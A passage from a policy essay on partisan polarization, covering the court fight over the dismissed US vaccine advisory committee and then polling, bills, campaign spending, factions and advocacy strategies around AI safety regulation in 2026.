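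Even so, the Act kept climate policy largely out of party competition for about 15 years, much longer than American climate advocates managed. Repeal will first require the Conservatives or Reform to win a general election.

### The vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, or ACIP, has advised the CDC on vaccines since 1964. The Surgeon General set it up without a statute, and it works under a charter issued by the federal health department. But Congress later gave its advice unusual force by requiring most private insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge. Its recommendations also determine which vaccines Medicaid provides, which ones veterans get, and which ones the government buys for low-income children. States wrote its recommendations into their own rules, and doctors, insurers and health departments in Republican and Democratic states all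 depended on it.

Members served staggered terms, so a new administration would normally wait years to appoint a majority. But the health secretary alone appointed them. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a Republican and a doctor, voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary after saying that Kennedy had promised to leave the committee's recommendations unchanged. On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members, and he named replacements two days later.

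Kennedy's department said that the old members had too many ties to drug companies. It also noted that the Biden administration had appointed all 17, 13 of them in 2024, and that without the dismissals Trump could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are designed to make each administration accept its predecessor's choices for a while, but the department treated this as an attempt to restrict it.

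The new committee weakened the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccination for newborns. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued.

Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour on 16 March (Murphy 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He relied on a general law that requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" and on the committee's own charter, which calls for expertise in vaccines. He found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had usually taken about two years and involved a public call for candidates, but Kennedy had taken less than four months. Murphy also concluded that Congress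 had written the committee into so many laws that the CDC could not change the childhood schedule without consulting it. The government's lawyers argued that no court could review the schedule, even if the secretary recommended an injection that gave people measles.

Judge Murphy blocked the new childhood vaccine schedule, suspended the committee's votes and barred 13 members from serving. The administration appealed only the order barring the members, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*. The statutes therefore protected the old recommendations better than they protected the committee. Doctors could sue under them, and the earlier schedule was restored without a vote in Congress.

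They could not produce a working committee, though. It has too few members to act and did not meet between the ruling and the appeal hearing on 6 October. In their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), government lawyers complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture" of the immunisation system. At the hearing, the chief judge of the appeals court said that Murphy had not explained his legal basis for blocking the appointees. The duty to cover a vaccine depends on the committee's recommendation, and nobody can recommend a new one during the freeze. Murphy is also a Biden appointee, and CIDRAP's *Vaccine lawsuit against Kennedy could reach Supreme Court* reports that Robert Malone, one of the barred members, called him a "rogue judge".

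### The replacements

Doctors began creating alternatives to federal vaccine advice without waiting for the courts. In April 2025, two months before the dismissals, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre launched the Vaccine Integrity Project with money from a foundation of the Walmart heiress Christy Walton. The project reviews the evidence on vaccines and leaves the recommendations to medical societies. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own childhood vaccine schedule that August, and societies of family doctors and obstetricians also issued advice that differed from the CDC's.

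States formed alliances as well. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii began issuing joint recommendations in September 2025, and a group of north-eastern states did the same. In October, 15 governors, all Democrats, announced a wider public health alliance. Vermont, in the north-eastern group, was one of the few members with a Republican governor.

None of these bodies has the legal powers Congress gave ACIP. On the day the academy published its schedule, Kennedy warned that doctors who departed from the CDC's list might lose federal liability protection for vaccine injuries. Murphy agreed that changes to the list affect doctors' liability. States can order the insurers they regulate to cover more vaccines, as California did. But federal law exempts most large employers' health plans from these orders, and a medical society cannot tell the government which vaccines to buy for poor children.

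Insurance coverage has held up so far, mostly for other reasons. In September 2025, the main insurers' association promised to keep covering, through the end of 2026, everything ACIP had recommended before that month. The vaccines that the CDC downgraded in January also stayed covered, according to the Arizona Public Health Association's *Issues a Preliminary Injunction*, because the CDC told doctors to discuss them with each family and did not withdraw them altogether. Murphy found that the change still left doctors doing unpaid work to counsel families about the new schedule and led medical societies to divert money and staff from other projects.

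School vaccination figures cannot yet show whether the replacements have worked. Children who started kindergarten in the autumn of 2026 received most of their vaccines as babies and toddlers, before Kennedy took office. The first children born after the dismissals will start kindergarten in about 2030.

The earlier evidence from polls is mixed. In early 2026, slightly fewer than half of adults told KFF they trusted the CDC for vaccine information, down from more than 60% in 2023. Much of the recent fall was among Democrats, who used to be the agency's strongest supporters. The replacements have given these Democrats another official source, but there is no sign that Republicans have been won over. The vaccine experiment in which corrections worked only when they came from a person's own party suggests that Democratic governors are badly placed to persuade them.

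The state alliances probably harden the partisan split. If the recommended vaccine schedule depends on which party governs a state, people can easily come to see it as that party's schedule. Republican-led Florida's plan to end school vaccine requirements also adds to the split. Democratic governors still had a good reason to act, because their pharmacists, insurers and schools needed a schedule to follow, and by then the federal one was changing without the usual review.

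The medical societies have a better chance of reaching both parties. KFF has consistently found that parents of both parties trust their own child's doctor more than any government agency, and Republican parents are likely to hear the academy's advice from a paediatrician they already know. But the academy is also suing a Republican administration, which gives sceptics a reason to treat it as an opponent. The academy could hardly have avoided suing, because the lawsuit restored the federal schedule in all 50 states, which the parallel schedules could never have done.

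### Which features made the difference

| Body | Who could remove its leaders or members | Who relied on its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | The president | A few officials and negotiators | Congress abolished it in 1999 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | A board split evenly between the parties | Mainly committee chairs | Congress stopped its money in 1995 |
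| Congressional Budget Office | Either chamber of Congress | Both parties, on nearly every major bill | Still working |
| Climate Change Committee | British and devolved ministers | Ministers, Parliament and the courts | Still working, but the Conservatives want to repeal its Act |
| ACIP | The health secretary | Doctors, insurers and states of both parties | Kennedy replaced every member, and a court blocked 13 of the new ones |

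Four of the five institutions had a founding statute, and Congress still closed two of those, so a statute alone does not explain which survived. It did affect what opponents had to do to close an institution. Opponents of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency needed a new law, and got one as part of a bargain. The vaccine advisers had no statute of their own, but their supporters could go to court because other laws depended on the committee's work. Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment could not, because no judge can make Congress fund an office it has decided to close.

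Balanced appointments were not enough either. The Office of Technology Assessment had the fairest appointment rules of the five but was the first to close, because few of the Republicans who took over the House had ever used it. Millions of people in both parties relied on ACIP, but one official, a longtime opponent of its advice, could dismiss every member. Fixed terms would have helped only somewhat. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several commissions whose terms the law protected, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out while their cases continued.

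Of the five institutions, only the Congressional Budget Office is used by the people with the power to destroy it. Legislators could remove its director or cut its budget, but they need its estimates for their next bill and know they will need them again when the other party is in charge. This dependence protects the office more than its formal safeguards, which are ordinary. The arrangement would be hard to copy because very few technical bodies produce something that politicians of both parties need every week.

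A body also lasts longer if it does not depend on both parties wanting the same outcome. The Climate Change Committee and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency each existed to pursue a goal, and became vulnerable when one party no longer shared it. Advocates can avoid this by asking for a body that only measures and reports, though it will sometimes publish figures that help the other side, as the Congressional Budget Office did when it analyzed Clinton's health plan.

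## How far AI safety has become tied to a party by late 2026

Advocates of AI safety want governments to require the companies that build the most powerful AI systems to test them for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and let outsiders check the test results. Many also want officials to have the power to delay or stop a system whose developer cannot show that it is safe.

Such requests are easier to turn into lasting institutions while both parties still accept them. The measures of recovery, from opinion polls to official decisions, can also show how far a cause has become tied to one party. By late 2026 Democratic and Republican voters were much closer on AI than on climate change, but the parties' national leaders were far apart.

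### What voters think

In late September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, according to a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The gap between the parties was 22 points, compared with 56 points on federal climate policy in March 2026.

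The partisan gap depends heavily on the question. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked about particular safeguards in June and found almost no difference between the parties, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a wider gap on whether there should be more regulation in general. The table adds three questions: whether people would choose safety or innovation, from *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters; how serious the risks are, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); and whether the government has done enough, from an Annenberg survey described by ScienceBlog.

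| Answer | Date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | June | 72% | 72% | 0 | Tech.co |
| Don't build powerful AI until people can control it | June | 84% | 83% | 1 | Tech.co |
| Guarantee an off switch | June | 88% | 83% | 5 | Tech.co |
| Put safety before innovation | September | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
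| More regulation of AI | October | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research |
| AI is developing too fast | September | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| The risks are very serious | September | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| The government has done too little | Early in the year | 77% | 53% | 24 | ScienceBlog |

The first three questions describe a safeguard without mentioning a party or an opponent. The last asks people to judge Trump's government, and a Republican who wants safety tests may still be reluctant to criticise him. The question about how serious the risks are doesn't mention the government, so it is probably better evidence that Democrats have begun to feel more strongly.

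People may also support a safeguard less once they hear its downsides, as happened with the nuclear freeze when pollsters mentioned Soviet cheating. For AI, the usual objection is competition with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Trump's voters gave more weight to keeping the lead. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

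Public support for AI safety standards persists when a poll question mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Even if all the opponents were Republicans, most Republicans would not have been opposed.

Republicans used to be the more worried party, while Democrats were more likely to have mixed or positive feelings about AI, according to Tech Brew (2025). By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, 2025). No single question tracks the change since then, but Democrats are more worried in every 2026 survey in the table that asked about pace or risk. The parties viewed AI companies much alike in 2024, The Washington Times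 (2026) reported in May, but Democrats now have almost no favourable view of them.

Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend partly on who is president. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a reversal. Democrats want new rules more than Republicans do, but have less confidence in the administration that would enforce them.

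General political ideology seems to matter less for AI policy than for climate policy. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, 2,012 of them American, in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, public or private control, and national or international rules. Left-right views made no difference to their choices. People who thought AI risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. The result pools seven countries and predates the political fights of 2026, so it may not hold for American party loyalties now. But it suggests that Republicans have no strong ideological reason to oppose safety rules, whereas belief in free markets is one of the best predictors of climate denial.

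Voters do not clearly favor either party on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among registered voters in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), the Democrats led by 42% to 29%. That question recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which probably pushed some doubters to choose a side.

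Naming politicians brings out party loyalty. In a survey described in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was still about ten points narrower than the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy.

### The 99–1 vote and later bills

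In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision banning states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the provision and would have voted against the bill. Senators later changed the provision to withhold federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure from states that regulated AI. Governors and state officials of both parties objected for weeks, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

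Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and exempting some laws, including those protecting children. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to this and then backed out. Blackburn, Susan Collins of Maine and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey backed an amendment to remove the ban, according to Inside Privacy. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against.

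Cruz tried to make opposition to the ban on AI regulation look left-wing. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he blamed "transgender groups", California's governor and people who wanted to "mandate woke AI", without mentioning the many Republican officials who also opposed the ban. He then voted against the ban himself in the 99-1 vote that defeated it.

The vote is weaker evidence of support for AI safety than its margin suggests. Cantwell spoke of state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and Blackburn was concerned about children and privacy. A senator could also vote yes just to defend states' rights. Unanimity can also be short-lived. The Senate voted 95 to 0 on the terms of a climate treaty in 1997, just before the parties' voters moved apart on climate.

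Later bills show more about what the advocates asked for. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for evaluation. A year later John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, also describes a proposal by Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison.

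Requirements to test and report have attracted sponsors from both parties, while the most prominent proposal for a ban has come from the left. The president could veto even the narrower bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. The morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought the Democrats might reach 56 Senate seats, which would leave them 11 short.

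### Biden's order and Trump's policy

Executive-branch decisions have been much more partisan than votes in Congress. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so Republicans who had no objection to safety tests had other reasons to dislike it. The party said in its 2024 platform that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The government's AI testing centre continued under a new name, though.

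Trump's 2025 AI plan called for fewer rules and faster construction permits. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order revived much of what the Senate had rejected five months earlier.

The administration has acknowledged some risks of AI. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) describes an accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026. It relies on the companies' own safeguards, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had circulated some of the language beforehand. A new government group then commissioned a report on AI risks in hacking, biology and loss of control. Trump accepts voluntary measures, but he opposes a slowdown and dismissed September's warnings as the work of "negative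 forces".

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has given Republicans another reason to distrust the advocates. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development across the industry. Sacks replied that companies worried about speed should slow themselves down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same.

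The charge of regulatory capture is plausible, since a large company can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one. The charge also appeals to people well beyond Sacks's party. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, has asked why Anthropic warns of catastrophe while planning a huge public share sale.

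In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals panel upheld the label in September 2026, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The case doesn't concern the safety laws that advocates want, but it may lead Republicans to see the best-known company supporting those laws as an opponent of their president.

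### Money in the midterms

Anthropic also paid for much of the pro-safety campaigning in 2026. By one count in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), committees that favoured stricter rules spent $44.4 million on the elections and industry-backed ones spent $27.9 million. Most of these committees were super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The $44.4 million combines spending by two groups with different strategies.

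| Network | Main donors | How it treated the parties | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | A separate committee for each party | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First (AI safety) | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its non-profit arm | A separate committee for each party | The four Democrats Gage names won; four of the five Republicans lost |
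| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (populist) | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat | All ten lost |

Gage credits the populist committees with 11 wins out of 11, but that counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both committees opposed him, so they had ten targets. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and at least seven in the Senate. Public First's record is hard to interpret for the same reason, because its Democrats would have done well and its Republicans badly even if nobody had mentioned AI.

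Industry donors did not always choose candidates by their views on AI either. The Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backed Republicans, spent $810,000 supporting Collins, who had sponsored the amendment against the ban on state laws. It also spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, who said in September that Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development". Both candidates lost. Control of the Senate apparently mattered more to these donors than the candidates' positions on AI.

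Leading the Future began with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The group still has more than $20 million and says it will campaign in 2028.

### Did AI affect the results?

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but poll results differ on how much AI mattered to voters. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though more said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name their most important issue unprompted, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) concludes that AI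 added to wider worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills but decided few votes.

Both parties campaigned on AI. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. A super PAC aligned with Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

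Most people still don't consider AI a top political issue, but the share who do has risen quickly. In December 2025, 7% of people in Navigator's surveys put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026, 21% did, about the same share as for crime and taxes.

The clearest results were on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) reports that the Democrat Gina Hinojosa became governor of Texas after calling for an immediate halt to new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers".

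These votes are poor evidence of support for AI safety. People mostly object to data centres because of electricity bills, water and noise, and voters can reject one without having any view on dangerous models. Local ballots carry no party label, which makes it easier for Republicans to vote yes. The nuclear freeze also did well on local and state ballots, but it still became a Democratic cause in Congress.

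### Factions among Republicans and Democrats

The Republicans' dominant faction includes Trump, Sacks, Johnson and the investors behind Leading the Future. They think that AI will make the country rich, that regulation would protect today's largest companies, and that China would gain from any delay. They also want one light federal law instead of many state laws.

Populist Republicans distrust technology companies and want strict rules, often to protect children, workers or local control. Hawley has opened an investigation into AI's "existential risk". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, opposed Trump's attempts to override state laws. This faction includes senators and state officials but has no committee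 of its own to finance campaigns. Some conventional Republicans also accept limited federal requirements, as Thune's bill with Klobuchar shows.

Democrats agree that AI safety is urgent but disagree about what to do. Sanders and Casar want to stop the most advanced AI work. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a bipartisan Senate committee with power to demand documents, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants federal reviews of OpenAI's models. Other Democrats are on better terms with the industry, including Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who won with help from Leading the Future. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026), Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect the new majority to fracture because voters elected many types of Democrat who have no shared plan.

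The committees that want stricter rules also disagree about whether the cause should belong to one party. Public First wants it to belong to both. The populist committees want the Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI money, which would deliberately make the issue partisan. Barack Obama has privately urged Democrats to make AI a top priority. Doing so could help pass laws, but it could also put off Republican voters, as Democratic leaders' statements on climate change appear to have done.

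### Where the split runs

In late 2026 the widest split on AI safety was between Republican voters and the Republican leadership in Washington. Most Republican voters wanted more AI regulation. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of the president's overall performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Democratic leaders were much closer to their voters, although they had not agreed on a bill.

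Social class may also explain some of the gap between voters and leaders. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Politicians and their donors tend to come from these groups.

AI safety is therefore partly tied to the Democrats. The tie is strong in presidential policy, weaker in campaign money and in opinions about the pace of AI, and almost absent in opinions about particular safeguards. Still, the partisan gaps among voters are not trivial for a new issue. The gap over COVID-19 vaccines started smaller than the one over the pace of AI and nearly doubled within a year.

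Trump may yet move Republican voters towards his position on AI. *Trump and AI* found that 42% of Republicans were unsure what they thought of his AI policy, and people without a settled view are the most likely to follow a leader's cue. But after he had promoted AI for almost two years, most Republicans still wanted more rules. He also failed to win many of them over to the COVID-19 vaccines.

A Democratic bill in the new Congress would be the hardest test so far of how partisan AI safety has become. The Senate's 99–1 vote was about a ban few senators wanted to defend, and no senator has yet had to choose between supporting a safety law and siding with a president of their own party who threatens to veto it.

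## Which recovery strategies carry over to AI safety

A Republican senator could more easily defy Trump over an AI safety bill if voting for it did not look like joining the Democrats. To make that possible, some advocates would keep AI safety separate from every other dispute, while others welcome outspoken champions from either party because the cause is already popular. Advocates also disagree about whether to build a mass movement or rely on experts.

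### Sticking to one cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that many AI safety advocates undermine their warnings by commenting on housing, the Middle East or campus culture. It compares them to an imaginary astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people start to wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention to spare.

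The essayist accepts that AI safety is political, since its advocates want governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies and sign treaties with rivals. The essayist advises them to take part in those disputes but stay out of others. Safety organisations would endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety itself, and people with prominent public roles would keep their views on other causes private. Advocates would also recruit champions on both the left and the right, because climate change divided the parties despite messages meant for everybody.

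Some evidence from public health supports staying silent on unrelated subjects. The open letter that health professionals signed in June 2020 gave conservatives a reason to doubt the pandemic rules, and in experiments scientists lost credibility when they showed party loyalty. Climate is a weaker example, because it is unclear how far environmental groups had taken up other liberal causes when the gap between the parties opened. Staying silent also cannot stop opponents from tying a cause to other disputes, as anti-abortion groups did to PEPFAR and as Ted Cruz tried to do over his proposed ban on state AI laws. But an organisation gives up little by staying silent, so the practice is worth keeping even if it helps only slightly.

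One reader replied that the silence had done a lot of harm. The reader saw the left as the natural home for people who want to restrain AI companies, and said that safety advocates who avoided it ended up taking jobs at those companies. The essayist answered that much of the left doubted AI would work well enough to be dangerous, and that several leading Republicans were also worried about AI. That description of the left is now out of date, since Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. It is now easier for safety advocates to ally with the left, but also easier for them to make the mistake of neglecting Republicans.

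### Champions from one party

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, garrison (2026) argued that partisan support does little harm to a cause that is already popular. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the deployment of federal agents in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record vehicle licence plates, many right-wing commenters said they disliked him but agreed. On this account, a politician who adopts a popular position gains from it without damaging it.

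The post also recommends funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk. It predicts that few groups would reject a donor who also funds the other side, unless the donor was a famous partisan such as George Soros. Trump matters most in this strategy because he is perhaps the only person who could bring about a pause in advanced AI development by himself.

These examples are suggestive, but Garrison chose them to make a point, and other pressures were at work. For example, Trump's retreat on tariffs in April 2025 also followed a sharp fall in government bond prices. The nuclear freeze is a fuller test. Many Republican voters still supported it after Democrats championed it, as Garrison would expect, but Republican senators shelved it. Climate is a less encouraging precedent, because Democratic leaders' statements appear to have made Republican voters more sceptical.

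How much a partisan sponsor hurts an AI safety proposal may depend on how settled people's views of it are. Party cues work best on technical subjects that people know little about. Large majorities of both parties already want safety tests and an off switch, so a Democratic champion would probably do those demands little harm. A proposal to license model auditors is much less familiar, and Republicans could easily base their view of it on who proposed it. Showing people the same AI proposal with sponsors from different parties would settle this, but nobody has run that experiment.

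The history of arms control supports the emphasis on Trump. Republican senators trusted Reagan's treaty partly because he was a hawk, and Trump, who has promoted AI for two years, would have similar credibility if he asked for limits. So far he has preferred voluntary measures. When companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

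### A mass movement or expert work

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues against building a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He says such a movement needs a stable demand, while AI safety policy has to change with the technology. A movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but no similar figure shows whether the risk from AI is falling.

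Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, inequality or technology companies, and politicians can satisfy them with laws that do little about dangerous models. His third objection is that safety funding can make popular support look inauthentic. He credits the defeat of the ban on state AI laws to Steve Bannon and Marsha Blackburn, who seemed to speak for real voters. If safety donors had already been organising populist conservatives, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the calls to Congress as paid for. He says administration officials already track safety money and discount advice they can trace to the big funders.

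Leicht would rather see small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. He later added that he welcomes public involvement and objects only to building it strategically (in reply to the reader comment *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*).

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026 by the AI policy news site Transformer, presents the opposing case. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies would shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to the public, wants advocates to approach parents worried about their children and neighbours worried about data centres. Existential risk ranked last among the public's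 AI concerns in a 2025 poll, so on this view advocates need allies to get it onto the agenda.

A climate campaigner writes in *Notes from the other existential risk* that, in their experience, arguments connected to daily life did more for climate policy than years of graphs and technical targets. The campaigner cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% were concerned about job loss and 27% about AI that escapes control. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites surveys of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while advocates were talking about it more, though this does not prove that the talk caused the fall. The same essay credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back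 safety measures. An argument that persuades legislators in private meetings may therefore work poorly in a public campaign.

The historical cases support parts of both positions. The evangelical climate alliance failed in much the way Leicht fears, because its funders pushed it to speak out before it had support in the churches. But the progressives and Tea Party Republicans who held down the defence budget worked together by agreeing only on a single number. PauseAI US, which wants to stop the development of the most powerful systems, uses a similar rule. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the group's organising director says anyone may join for any reason if they accept its proposed solution. A worried parent and a researcher can both support mandatory testing, even if only one of them fears extinction.

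Relying on experts has also led to losses. Transformer counts Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the insiders' successes, but the order did not outlast his presidency.

A movement also has less control over who acts in its name. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Majorities in both parties still wanted more AI regulation that October, so the attack does not seem to have turned voters against the cause. But Leicht worried mainly about how officials would react, which polls of voters do not measure.

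### A testing centre with three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's agency for measurements and technical standards. The institute's staff tested advanced models that companies submitted voluntarily. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reported that its main role stayed more or less the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI rules, took the change as a sign of support from both parties. Its president, Brad Carson, said the core mission was continuing under a new name.

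That seemed right for some months. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The next ten months went badly. The table draws mainly on Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) and an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

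| Month in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days |
| May | The Commerce Department deleted a web page section on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| June | The administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models |
| July | The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily |
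| October | The White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to two of Trump's advisers |
| November | The centre still had no permanent director |

By October it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

The centre kept its technical work but lost influence and the freedom to publish. It still tests models, and its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks and the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have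 tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that its results had little effect on the decision, which rival presidential advisers and cabinet members settled among themselves.

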